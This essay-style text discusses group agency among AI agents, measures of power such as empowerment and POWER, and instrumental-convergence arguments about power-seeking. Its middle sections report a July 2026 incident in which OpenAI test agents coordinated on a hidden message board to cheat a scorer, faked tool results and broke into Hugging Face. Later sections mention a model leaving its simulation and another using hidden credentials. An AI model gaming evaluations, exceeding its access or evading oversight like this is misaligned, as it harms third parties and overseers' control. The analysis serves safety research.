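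Now suppose the factory gives the copies a shared log. Each posts its planned order there, one copy adds up the totals, and any copy can put an order on hold. The log shows that the foundry is nearly full and badly needs cash, so the copies hold back thirty orders until it cuts its price by 10 percent. The log represents the foundry's situation, the copies are working towards a lower total bill, and they can use the holds to get it. The foundry's sales director should treat the fifty copies as one shrewd buyer, because if she studied a single copy, she wouldn't understand why it had stopped ordering castings it needed.

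### A view that most members reject

A puzzle called the discursive dilemma shows that a group's beliefs can't always be whatever most of its members believe. Suppose three copies must decide whether to sign a two-year contract with the foundry. The factory's rule is to sign if the castings are good enough and the foundry is financially sound, and not otherwise. The copies have read different documents and reach different answers.

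| | Are the castings good enough? | Is the foundry sound? | Sign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Copy B | Yes | No | No |
| Copy C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority views are inconsistent, even though each copy's own views are consistent. Most copies believe the castings are good, most believe the foundry is sound, and most accept the rule that the group should sign if both are true, yet most vote against signing. A group that adopted the majority view on every question would contradict itself and could not be relied on to act on its beliefs.

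The group can avoid this inconsistency by voting only on whether to sign. It then refuses, but without an agreed reason. It can instead vote on the two factual questions and apply the rule to the answers. It then signs, although two of its three members think it shouldn't. If the rule also required a fair price, and each copy doubted a different one of the three requirements, each requirement would pass by two votes to one, so the group would sign a contract that all its members opposed.

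The votes and the procedure settle the group's view on signing, but you can't work out that view just by asking its members about signing. You also need to know the procedure and what the group has already decided. For List and Pettit, this is why a group agent can have views of its own.

A group isn't an agent just because it has a property that its members lack individually. *Who governs the swarm?* (Baronchelli, 2026) describes an experiment in which Baronchelli and his colleagues rewarded language models for choosing the same name as a partner. The population could develop a strong preference for one name even when no model showed that preference individually. This preference is a real property of the population, and testing the models one at a time would miss it. But the population had no goal that the name served, so it was more like a crowd that has come to walk on the left than an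 agent.

### Firms as the first artificial agents

List argues that if group agents are real, artificial agents are much older than computers, because a firm is an agent that people made and that is distinct from any human being. He therefore suggests treating group agency as a special case of artificial intelligence. In a conversation that Franklin and Rachman published in *Q&A* in October 2026, he called group agents arguably "the first instances of artificial agents" and named the Roman Catholic Church as one of the oldest surviving examples. He does not think all the lessons carry over to AI, but he sees the long experience of holding companies liable as a template.

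One weakness of the comparison with a firm is that a firm consists of people who already have beliefs and goals and can understand what it is trying to do. Someone who thinks that acting requires a mind could accept that a firm acts, because its staff have minds, and still deny that fifty copies of a language model do. A firm also comes closer than most software to meeting the biological standard, since it has to earn enough to pay the people who keep it going.

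Franklin, who works on the safety of AI agents at Google DeepMind, asked List whether that year's incidents were early signs of group agency or still only collections of individual agents. List called the developments scary for society and fascinating to study, then discussed what happens when people pool their judgments. In the 1990s, Nicholas Miller marked multiple-choice exams at the University of Maryland and added an imaginary student who gave the class's most common answer to each question. This "plurality student" scored much higher than the average real student.

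The mathematics behind such results is simple. If three people are each right 70 percent of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right with probability

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784

Pooling answers improves accuracy only if the agents make different mistakes. If three copies of one model are each right 70 percent of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority answer is also right 70 percent of the time. Pooling also doesn't produce an agent by itself. The plurality student gave excellent answers but wanted nothing and couldn't have sat another exam. By List's conditions, a group of AI agents is itself an agent only if it is suitably organised, regardless of its size or the quality of its combined answers.

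### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The fullest public account of how the agents worked together is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026). Two of the three work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

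OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on hacking exercises and meant to keep them isolated from one another. Between 30 and 40 percent of the exercises may have been impossible to solve in the required way. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task found a place where other agents could read its messages, and asked for help there. About 1,200 agents eventually used this message board, posting more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Around 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, including over 90 percent of the 533 that were active on the board when it took off. About 95 percent of the agents involved ran on the same unreleased model.

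Most of them seem to have been trying to cheat on the test. Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any exercise. But they believed that an automated scorer would read their records and reject answers they had obtained improperly. They looked for ways to fool it and hoped to find clues at Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that 100 agents wrote down as they joined, and an agent could have more than one reason.

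| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| To obtain shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Another agent had assigned the work | 25 |
| To help peers or the collective | 21 |

The researchers did not have time to check these labels closely, and what a model writes may not be what moved it.

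OpenAI did not know that its agents were attacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If the agents were only tools, OpenAI attacked Hugging Face unintentionally by running the test, as you might alert a burglar by turning on a light. If the agents themselves acted, OpenAI created the conditions for an attack carried out by either 700 separate agents or one group.

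### One agent or seven hundred alike

Rao's *Walter Mitty Effects in AI Incident* describes two opposite readings of the incident. Some people see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, with institutions and members who sacrificed themselves. Sceptics see an ordinary security failure in a badly isolated test. The sceptics may be right about why the attack was possible, but that doesn't settle what carried it out.

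The simplest explanation is that one model, run many times, did the same thing many times. Each agent had a similar task and a similar inclination to cheat when the task proved impossible. This explains why 97 out of 100 gave the same reason for joining, and why only a quarter mentioned an assignment. Two agents also separately thought of setting up a personal mailbox on the board, about five hours apart. On this reading, the 700 resemble the fifty copies that all chose the same foundry.

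The blogger thezvi (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, stresses that these were distinct agents with their own tasks, not assistants created by a central system. He thinks they cooperated much as functional decision theory would predict. In that theory, an agent chooses as if it were deciding for everyone who reasons the same way, so it has a reason to help even when it could leave the work to others. But he also notes cases of recruitment and peer pressure, which are harder to explain this way because agents who all reason alike shouldn't need to persuade each other.

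One agent promised to run an experiment that would probably ruin its own chance of passing, then tried to put it off for two hours. Another agent pressed it to keep its word because the result would "save hundreds". The reluctant agent wrote that it should "obey collective" and appears to have given in, though Wijk and colleagues could not confirm that it ran the experiment. It already expected the scorer to fail it, so it had less to lose by complying.

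A shared disposition also doesn't explain which agent did what. One coordinating agent sent roughly a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Agents assigned "owners" to shared files and used the words HOLD and VETO to stop one another. When one owner fell silent and its file disappeared, a teammate had a spare copy but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could replace the file. The teammate looked up what the team had done before, announced a countdown, received no veto and replaced the file. The owner later returned and thanked the teammate. Explaining the delay requires knowing the team's rules as well as the model's habits.

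Other rules worked badly. One agent gave the rest about forty seconds to veto a risky plan, then went ahead when nobody answered. Many agents ignored holds. Still, the term "swarm" probably makes the group sound less organised than it was. *When Models Identify as a Swarm* lists the usual features of a swarm, including an absence of leaders, simple behaviour by each member and communication mostly between neighbours, and none of these describes the board well.

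The agents on the board meet List's first condition fairly clearly. They kept a shared record and corrected it. For example, when their computing environments began restarting without warning, they first blamed a shortage of memory, then dropped the idea after many agents reported restarts with no shortage. The other two conditions are less clear. Nearly every agent already wanted to fool the scorer, so a separate group goal adds little to the explanation. Wijk and colleagues report nothing like the discursive dilemma, in which a group is committed to something that most of its members reject. The closest case is that many agents recognised the attack as outside their task and joined anyway. One wrote "peers doing it. We should continue", much as a hesitant worker might join a strike because colleagues had.

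The 700 therefore look more like strikers than like a firm. Some of the smaller teams, with their owners, vetoes and precedents, came closer to being group agents, at least for a few hours. Even that depends on whether the teams' behaviour requires a group-level explanation. Spiegel (2026), in *The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals*, contrasts List and Pettit's theory with an account, based on the psychologist Michael Tomasello's work, of how individuals align their intentions. If agents that aligned their intentions in this way would have behaved just as the teams did, we need not suppose that a further agent existed.

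### Records that would settle it

The agents that never found the board would be a good comparison. If many of them tried to attack outside companies by themselves, a shared disposition explains more of the incident and the group less. Wijk and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because OpenAI had selected their transcripts by looking for agents that used the board or showed signs of the intrusion.

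Better still, researchers could run the agents again with a changed board, for instance by adding a false veto, removing the coordinator or giving the teams a different aim from their members. A group agent should adjust as a whole, perhaps by replacing the coordinator, in ways that its members would not alone. This experiment would apply the causal test for agency to a group. OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the main model and does not let its own researchers use it, so nobody can run the experiment on the agents that did most of the work.

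The existing records are extensive but imperfect. Wijk and colleagues estimate that their records cover a bit over 90 percent of the agents' activity on the board. They had to reconstruct the time of each action, and in at least 7 percent of the transcripts agents had faked the results of some of their own tool calls. There was too much text for people to read, so the researchers relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read it, a model that also ran about 5 percent of the agents. It tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, and the researchers worried that it might make the agents seem better coordinated than they were.

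At first, the researchers weren't sure that each name on the board belonged to one agent, and the agents had the same trouble. After one agent accidentally posted as another, at least 19 began publishing cryptographic keys so that others could check who had written a message. A restart could also return an agent's memory to an earlier state but leave its later messages on the board, so the agent might read messages it had no record of writing.

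Standards in development may lead to better records. Srinivasan (2026) describes work by NIST, the US standards agency, on verifiable identities for AI agents and shared formats for logging their tool calls and decisions. These would help the factory find out which of its fifty copies dropped a supplier. To show that the copies had acted as one, the logs would also have to record which messages each copy read before deciding.

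### Whether the whole can have more agency than its parts

Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* that a system of AI agents, people and tools can have more agency than any of its components. They say a system has "functional agency" if it can choose actions that further an objective, represent how actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. Each ability comes in degrees. A system may know only that two things tend to occur together, know what would happen if it intervened, or be able to imagine what would have happened if it had acted differently. Miehling and colleagues place language models at the lowest of these levels and self-driving cars at the middle one. They argue that interaction between a system's parts can raise the level of the whole even when the parts stay simple.

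In the July incident, for example, an agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could never see what the scorer did next. Some agents left behind small programs that would post a message to the board when the scorer started. One of these messages revealed the beginning of the command that ran it. The agents on the board thus learned what happened after submission, even though each could submit only once and none could observe the result for itself.

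A critic could say that the members only became better informed, as a scientist does by reading about other people's experiments. Each agent that read the message knew its contents, and no extra mind was needed to know them. This is a fair objection to the idea of a collective mind. It is a weaker objection to the claim about functional agency, which concerns what a system can find out and do, because no member alone could have acted, observed the result and adapted to it.

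The gain in ability is easier to show than the gain in agency. Wijk and colleagues think the agents on the board did several things that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have done, even over a long run. But the researchers found it hard to tell how much of the coordination helped and how much was a distraction. By 13 July, the agents had not found a general way to fool the scorer.

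OpenAI was not using a scorer that read the agents' records. The agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had worked out in the first few hours. They got the mistaken idea from a research paper about the exercises, so an agent working alone might have made the same mistake, but the board helped to spread it. Agents on the board warned newcomers not to look at the correct answers, in case the scorer detected it.

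## How influence over outcomes is measured

The factory's fifty copies clearly had more influence over the foundry than one copy would have had, but the difference is hard to measure. Dahl's M measures the effect of one move on one person. It leaves out the agent's other possible moves and any effects on things other than people. Researchers in robotics, AI and economics have developed broader measures, which sometimes rank the same agents' influence differently.

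### Empowerment in bits

Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions can determine what the agent later observes, whatever its goals are. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv proposed it in 2005. *Empowerment* (Salge, Glackin and Polani, 2013) introduces the measure with the example of a corkscrew, which is better to own than not, even if you have no bottle to open today. People also prefer being rich, healthy and free to being poor, ill and imprisoned, before they have decided what to do with these advantages. Like the corkscrew, these advantages let a person's actions determine more of what they later observe.

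The measure comes from information theory. The entropy of a quantity X is the amount of uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

Here p(x) is the probability that X takes the value x, and the sum runs over all possible values. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of 0. Now let A be an agent's action and S what its sensors register afterwards. The mutual information between them is

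I(A; S) = H(S) − H(S | A)

where H(S | A) is the uncertainty about the result that remains once we know the action. Empowerment is the largest value that this can take:

E = max I(A; S), over all choices of p(a)

where p(a) is the probability of the agent taking each action. Because of the maximum, E depends on what the agent could do and not on what it does.

If every action has one certain result, H(S | A) is zero and E is log₂ of the number of different results. Suppose that before it signs the exclusivity clause, the purchasing agent can order seals from any of three suppliers or order nothing. These four actions have four different results, so E = log₂ 4 = 2 bits. If two of the suppliers ship identical seals from the same warehouse, and the agent can't tell the deliveries apart, there are only three results and E = log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If the bank freezes the factory's account,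 nothing arrives whatever the agent does, so there is only one result and E = log₂ 1 = 0.

Unreliable results also reduce empowerment. Suppose the agent must choose between two suppliers, and a careless broker sends 10 percent of orders to the wrong one. Once we know which supplier the agent chose, the remaining uncertainty is

H(S | A) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

Mutual information is greatest when the agent chooses each supplier half the time, which makes H(S) equal to 1 bit. So E ≈ 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits, and a 10 percent error rate removes almost half the agent's control. If the broker made a mistake 90 percent of the time, E would also be 0.53 bits, because an agent that knew this could order from the supplier it didn't want.

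An action can also be a sequence of moves. In a maze that Salge and colleagues describe, an agent can move north, south, east or west, or stay put. It can make five moves in 5⁵ = 3,125 ways. On open ground these lead to only 61 different squares, so its five-step empowerment is log₂ 61, or about 5.9 bits, compared with 2.3 bits for a single move. An empowerment figure therefore means little without the number of moves it covers.

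Empowerment also depends on what the agent can observe. The purchasing agent never learned that a rival supplier had shut a production line, so the closure adds nothing to its empowerment. The formula in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (Shah, Polani and colleagues, 2026) includes a "sensor" that selects which parts of the future count. A regulator could choose a sensor that covered the rival's production. Shah and colleagues treat other agents' actions as noise, so another buyer who unpredictably took up the suppliers' capacity would lower the purchasing agent's empowerment. They leave influence over other agents, which Dahl wanted to measure, for later work.

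An agent may be wrong about how much control it has. *Active Inference* (2026) calls the control an agent could have in principle "objective empowerment", and the control it believes it has "subjective empowerment". If the purchasing agent mistakenly believes that one of its three suppliers has closed, its objective empowerment is still 2 bits, but its subjective empowerment is 1.58 bits. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) treats empowerment as a property of the interface between an agent and its environment, so connecting the purchasing agent to more suppliers would increase its empowerment even if its underlying model stayed the same.

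### Having control and using it

*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes potential empowerment from effective empowerment. Potential empowerment is the maximum that Klyubin and colleagues defined, the most information an agent's behavior could transmit to the future. Effective empowerment is the information that a particular way of behaving actually transmits. The paper illustrates the first with a hiker who climbs to a peak where many trails lead down and stays there, and the second with a hiker who keeps setting off down different trails. To calculate effective empowerment, Ji and colleagues give an agent a set of skills, such as "take the north trail", have it use each equally often, and measure how much knowing which skill it used reveals about where it ends up.

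Researchers often confuse effective empowerment with potential empowerment. Ji and colleagues point out that many methods for training agents to discover skills increase effective empowerment, although their developers sometimes describe the aim as empowerment in general. A system trained this way learns to do many different things from its starting point, while one that seeks potential empowerment looks for a better starting point, which is closer to what people mean by gaining power.

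Salge and colleagues conjectured that seeking empowerment would help an agent with a wide range of later tasks. Ji and colleagues prove a version of this for environments with a finite number of states. The more potential empowerment a state has, the better an agent starting there is guaranteed to be able to adapt to a reward it doesn't yet know. The proof assumes the possible rewards do not favour some directions over others. Without that assumption, an agent in a highly empowered state may be unable to adapt at all.

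The guarantee also fails when states vary continuously. Suppose the purchasing agent could time each payment to the microsecond and observe exactly when it arrived. It would have an enormous number of distinguishable options and therefore high empowerment, but the factory would hardly benefit, because differences of microseconds don't matter to suppliers.

### POWER as an average over goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, start from the idea that power is the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Money is a form of power because it helps with most goals, and a person in handcuffs has little power because they hinder most goals. Turner and colleagues represent a goal by a reward function R, which gives each state of the world a number. They then calculate how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions:

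POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's current state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V*(s, γ) is the largest total discounted reward the agent could expect from s under the reward function R. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can't change that. The factor (1 − γ)/γ turns the total into an average reward per step. The formula averages over reward functions drawn from a chosen distribution.

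Suppose the factory must settle on one seal supplier for good, and the worth of each supplier is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. If only one supplier is available, POWER is the average of a single draw, 1/2. If n suppliers are available, the agent can pick the best. The probability that all n draws are below x is xⁿ, so the expected best is

∫₀¹ (1 − xⁿ) dx = n/(n + 1)

With three suppliers, the factory's POWER is 3/4. An exclusivity clause that permanently tied the factory to one of them would reduce that to 1/2.

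| Suppliers to choose from | Empowerment (bits) | POWER |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 1.58 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 6.64 | 0.99 |

Going from three suppliers to a hundred quadruples empowerment but raises POWER by only about a third. POWER seems the better guide here, since the hundredth supplier will rarely be much better than the best of the other ninety-nine. But an agent with no choice still has a POWER of 1/2, because it may happen to like the only outcome available. Comparing the POWER of two states is therefore better than treating one state's POWER as an amount of control.

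Turner and colleagues also give cases in which counting final states misses differences in the choices available. Suppose the factory chooses between suppliers A and B in spring and between C and D in autumn. Under one contract, choosing A in spring commits it to C in autumn, and choosing B commits it to D. Under another, it can choose freely both times. The factory has two possible suppliers each season under both contracts, so its empowerment is 1 bit for either season. But if the two seasons matter equally and each supplier's worth is again random, its best plan is worth an average of 0.67 a season under the free contract and 0.62 under the tied one. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that empowerment can avoid this problem by counting whole histories instead of final states.

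POWER assumes that the agent acts perfectly for every goal, even when it doesn't know how. By this measure, you have the power to win the lottery, because nothing stops you from picking the winning number. Similarly, the purchasing agent could send a message containing the password to somebody else's bank account, even though it doesn't know the password. Turner and colleagues therefore define a second version of POWER that uses the best plans an agent actually knows, so an agent can gain POWER by learning while its surroundings stay the same. In their example, there are five possible end states, two of which an agent can reach only by finding one action among an astronomical number. With rewards drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent that acts at random has a POWER of 1/2. Its POWER rises to 3/4 once it learns to reach the three easy end states, and would rise to 5/6 if it found the other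 two.

POWER also depends on the chosen distribution over goals. If every goal in it rewards only being switched off, an agent that is switched off has as much POWER as possible. Turner and colleagues therefore identify which states have more POWER under most distributions, and their theorems about power-seeking depend on that comparison.

### Many switches but no way to the goal

An agent may control many outcomes that nobody cares about. We care whether a room is clean, for example, but not where each speck of dust lies. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that this can badly mislead an AI assistant that tries to empower a person.

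In one of its examples, a person wants to enter one of four rooms, and the assistant doesn't know which. She has three turns. The assistant can make either the doors or a board of seven switches work, but not both. With the board, on each turn she can flip one of the seven switches or wait. That gives 8³ = 512 possible histories, so her empowerment is log₂ 512 = 9 bits, but she can't enter any room. With the doors, she can enter any of the four rooms on any of the three turns, or never enter one. That gives only 13 histories, or 3.70 bits, but she can always reach her goal. An assistant that maximised her empowerment would give her the switches. Adding switches or turns can make the difference in empowerment as large as you like.

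POWER avoids the problem only if the distribution of goals reflects what people want. The seven switches have 128 possible patterns, while the doors give a person five options, because she can enter any of four rooms or stay outside. If we drew a random reward for every state of the building, including every switch pattern, a very patient person would have a POWER of 128/129 with the switches and 5/6 with the doors.

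Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect empowerment to people's goals through a quantity they call goal revelation. Let G be the person's goal and ξ the sequence of states that follows. Goal revelation, I(G; ξ), is how much an observer could learn about her goal by watching what happens. They prove that

B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ E

where I(A → ξ) is the information that her actions actually put into events, and E is her empowerment over whole histories. B is a minimum that they calculate from her probability of reaching each goal if she pursued it. If she nearly always gets what she is after, an observer can usually guess her goal from the result, so high success guarantees high revelation. Revelation can't exceed I(A → ξ) because her goal affects events only through her actions. And I(A → ξ) can't exceed E because E is the maximum over all the ways she could behave.

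The guarantee does not work in the other direction. Suppose a machine has two buttons, each of which delivers the product on its label 90 percent of the time and nothing otherwise. With two possible goals, goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If someone secretly swaps the wiring, the customer never gets what she wanted, but goal revelation is still 0.9 bits because an observer who knows about the swap can work out her goal. A customer who learned of the swap could press the other button, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues hold her behaviour fixed, which is realistic for someone who trusts the labels.

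They also compared the measures in 1,000 random environments, each with 50 states, eight actions and five possible outcomes. Every outcome was a possible goal and no labels were swapped, so neither problem could arise. Even so, the state with the most empowerment also had the most goal revelation in only 57.8 percent of the environments.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest that a company could use logs to monitor how much influence its users keep. It would record how often users achieve their goal and how many of the candidate goals each interaction satisfies, whether or not the user wanted them. It could then use these two figures to calculate a minimum for goal revelation. This minimum is also above zero if users consistently fail at exactly what they attempt, so the company should check the success rate too. All the results also depend on which goals are on the list of candidates. For example,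 someone who enjoyed flipping switches for its own sake would be better off with the board of switches.

### Power over a population

A navigation app that predicts a traffic jam can change where people drive, and so change the traffic it was predicting. *Performative Prediction* (2023) uses traffic forecasts to explain performative power, which is a platform's ability to steer the people who use it. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define it as

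P = max over f of (1/n) Σ E[d(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here f is an action the firm could take, such as changing its ranking software, and n is the number of participants. For each participant u, z(u) describes what she does now and z_f(u) what she would do if the firm took action f. The function d measures the distance between the two, E[ ] is an expected value, and the sum runs over all participants. So P is the average change the firm's most effective available action would cause.

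Suppose the purchasing agent deals with three suppliers and starts dropping those who are slow to reply. The suppliers then reply six hours, two hours and one hour sooner. The average change is three hours, so P is at least three hours, and it could be higher if some other action would have more effect. If we measured prices or payment terms, we would get a different P. Like Dahl's M, P requires no assumption about what anyone intended. We also don't need to know what the firm wants or how its market works.

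A firm can make good predictions by learning how people behave or by steering them into behaving more predictably. For example, the purchasing agent could learn which suppliers deliver late, or it could pressure all suppliers into a rigid schedule. Hardt and colleagues prove that P limits the benefit of steering, so a firm with little performative power can predict hardly any better than it would by only learning from its data.

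In their model, people change their behaviour to win a firm's approval, but only if they lose no more by changing than they gain from choosing the firm over their next best option. A monopolist that can treat each person differently has the most performative power, and two identical firms competing for the same people can end up with none. If competing firms collude, though, their power adds up to that of a monopolist. The forty pump manufacturers that buy through the same AI model haven't colluded, but calculating P for any one of them would miss the AI model's influence on all their purchasing.

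A single experiment can show that P is at least a certain size. Using an earlier study of search adverts, Hardt and colleagues estimated that moving an advert from second place to first adds 0.0048 clicks per showing, an increase of 21 percent. This is evidence about the whole population only if one person's adverts don't affect what another person clicks on. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) later ran their own experiment in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension that randomly rearranged search results, and they analysed tens of thousands of clicks.

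P does not distinguish good changes from bad ones unless the investigator chooses a distance that does. Otherwise, a supplier who replies sooner because she hired an assistant counts the same as one who replies sooner because she stopped having dinner with her family. P also leaves out everyone outside the chosen population, such as the rival supplier that shut its production line.

### Estimates for language-model agents

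Counting reachable states works in a maze, but not for an agent that reads and writes text, because there are endless ways to describe the same situation. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) introduces a method called EELMA that avoids this problem. A neural network converts each observation and action into a list of numbers, so that sentences with similar meanings get similar numbers. Other networks then learn to pick out, from a set of decoys, the observation that actually came later, once with the agent's action as an input and once without it. The difference in their scores estimates how many bits of information the action provides about later observations.

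This is an estimate of effective empowerment, so it depends on how an agent behaves. An agent that always did the same thing in the same situation would score zero, however much its actions mattered, because knowing its action would add no information beyond knowing the situation. Song and colleagues avoided this problem by giving the models many different goals.

The first tests of EELMA used text versions of a grid game and the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which players move disks between rods. Empowerment can also be calculated directly in these games, and EELMA's estimates had rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.94 with the directly calculated values. When models did not write out their reasoning before acting, their empowerment fell from 0.19 to 0.01 bits in the grid game and from 0.29 to 0.09 bits in the Tower of Hanoi.

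The researchers then had four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, carry out tasks on simulated websites. On three of the four types of site, models with more empowerment earned higher rewards, with correlations of 0.83 to 0.94. The shopping site showed no such relationship, perhaps because the hard part there was reasoning about prices. When the researchers pooled the results from all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39. Correlations were weaker still, between −0.04 and 0.16, for measures that only count how many different things an agent does.

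Song and colleagues removed the automatic login from a shop's administration page and hid the username and password elsewhere on the site. GPT-4o found them and logged in on 137 of 182 attempts. Typing valid login details had an average estimated empowerment of 0.268 bits, compared with −0.094 for invalid ones. The negative value is an approximation error, since true mutual information can't be negative. The factory could use a similar estimate to notice when its purchasing agent gained access to something important, without listing every important thing beforehand.

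EELMA also produced some misleading results. In a test of customer service for shops, small models called nonexistent tools and received a variety of error messages. Because their actions had varied effects, they scored higher than a larger model, although all of them failed almost every task. The Qwen model scored well on a simulated Reddit partly because, in 40 percent of its attempts, it left the simulation and went to real websites. Song and colleagues consider that score inflated because the model wasn't doing its task. But a measure of power, rather than usefulness, should detect an agent that leaves its test environment.

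These models are well behind current ones, so the method matters more than the figures. A current model would probably find the hidden password more often, but typing it would still be the step that opened the site.

### When people's wants change

None of these measures deals well with the kind of power Lukes described, which works by shaping what people want. Song and colleagues say that empowerment does not capture indirect influence over other agents' beliefs and decisions. POWER averages over goals that the agent itself might have, and Turner and colleagues did not yet know under what conditions seeking POWER would take power away from others.

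Performative power would measure the change in behaviour of the suppliers who grew proud of their monthly scores and stopped querying invoices. An investigator could also measure how much their preferences had changed by including their answers to a survey about payment terms in z(u). But P would be the same whether the purchasing agent had persuaded them with good arguments or worn them down.

Measures based on people's goals can give the wrong answer when those goals change. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues assume that a person's goal stays fixed during each interaction but may be different in the next. If suppliers who once wanted payment in thirty days now want only a high score, they will achieve their goals more often. A company that monitored its logs as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose could wrongly conclude that the suppliers had gained influence.

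To detect this kind of power, someone has to judge whether people's wants are really their own. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) tried to do this for 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort users' beliefs or lead them to value judgements that were not authentically theirs. They found severe cases in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, though these were much more common when people asked about relationships and other personal matters.

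## Whether goal-directed systems seek power

An agent can have a lot of influence without trying to get more. The purchasing agent's instructions mention only parts and prices, but a higher spending limit, access to more suppliers and protection from being switched off would all help it buy parts cheaply. According to a well-known argument, nearly any goal gives a capable planner reasons like these to seek power, so AI systems will tend to do so even if nobody asks them to.

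### The argument in six premises

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals, meaning things they want for their own sake, would favour the same means. This claim is known as instrumental convergence. An agent that wants paperclips and an agent that wants clean rivers both do better if they keep running, acquire resources, learn more and reason better. Both also have a reason to resist changes to their goals, since reprogramming a paperclip maker to destroy paperclips would leave fewer of them in the world. Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that Omohundro and Bostrom wrote little about power as such. Later writers classed most of these means as power because they make an agent better able to get what it wants.

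In 2021, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith built instrumental convergence into a longer argument about catastrophe. His argument concerns highly capable systems that make plans using a model of the world and have "strategic awareness", which means that the model represents fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people. With the claim about convergence written out as premise 3, the argument runs roughly as follows:

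1. It will become possible and affordable to build highly capable AI systems that plan and have strategic awareness.
2. People will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Power is useful for almost any final goal, and systems that plan well tend to pursue what is useful for their goals.
4. It will be much harder to build such systems without a tendency to seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that have the tendency but still look attractive to deploy.
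5. Some of the systems that people deploy will therefore seek power over humans, with serious effects.
6. This will grow until humanity is permanently disempowered, which would be a catastrophe.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of the six premises' probabilities. If each were 0.8, the conclusion would have a probability of 0.8⁶, or about 0.26.

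### One end state on the left, three on the right

Turner and colleagues, who devised the measure called POWER, tried to put premise 3 on a mathematical footing. A small case shows the idea. An agent can go left, to a single end state where it will stay for good, or right, to a room where it can choose among three end states. Give each of the four end states a reward, drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, so that ties have probability zero. Each end state is then equally likely to be the best of the four. An optimal agent heads for the best one, so

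P(going right is optimal) = 3/4

If the state on the left represents the system being switched off, staying on is optimal for three quarters of the goals drawn this way. With 99 end states on the right, it is optimal for 99 percent of goals.

The theorem doesn't need independent rewards. Four different values, say 0, 1, 2 and 3, can be assigned to the end states in 24 orders, and the highest value is on the right in 18 of them. Turner and colleagues count the same way. They start with any beliefs about the agent's reward function that cover finitely many possibilities, then swap the rewards between states in every possible way. There are at least as many resulting versions in which the side with more options is more likely to be optimal as versions in which the other side is. This is true however heavily the agent discounts the future.

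The environment needs a certain symmetry, in which renaming some states would turn the options the agent can reach on the left into part of those it can reach on the right. The agent must also have no other way into either region. Being switched off fits the left-hand side well, because designers usually represent it as one state that never changes.

The theorem assumes an agent that finds the best course of action for whatever reward it has. Turner and Prasad Tadepalli later extended the approach to imperfect agents, as long as changing their parameters can redirect them towards other outcomes. A bigger assumption is that every rearrangement of the rewards deserves equal weight. An agent that gets a reward of 3 for being off and less for everything else will always switch itself off. The theorem implies only that most rearrangements of its rewards would have kept it running.

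### What happens when goals are drawn differently

Developers don't draw goals out of a hat, and the size of the bias depends on how we imagine them being drawn. Suppose that the three states on the right differ only in the colour of a wall, and that no goal takes any account of the colour. They are then all worth the same, and going right is best for half of all goals instead of three quarters. If nine goals in ten ignore the colour, the share is

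0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.525

which is hardly a bias at all.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Dmitri Gallow asked which choices an agent would favour if we assumed very little about its desires. He found some convergent means, including keeping options open. But according to Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Gallow concluded that showing agents will seek power in a troubling sense requires assuming more about what they want. Gallow also warned against making the claim true by definition, which happens if "power" means the ability to pursue your ends effectively without giving anything up, since that ability is obviously useful.

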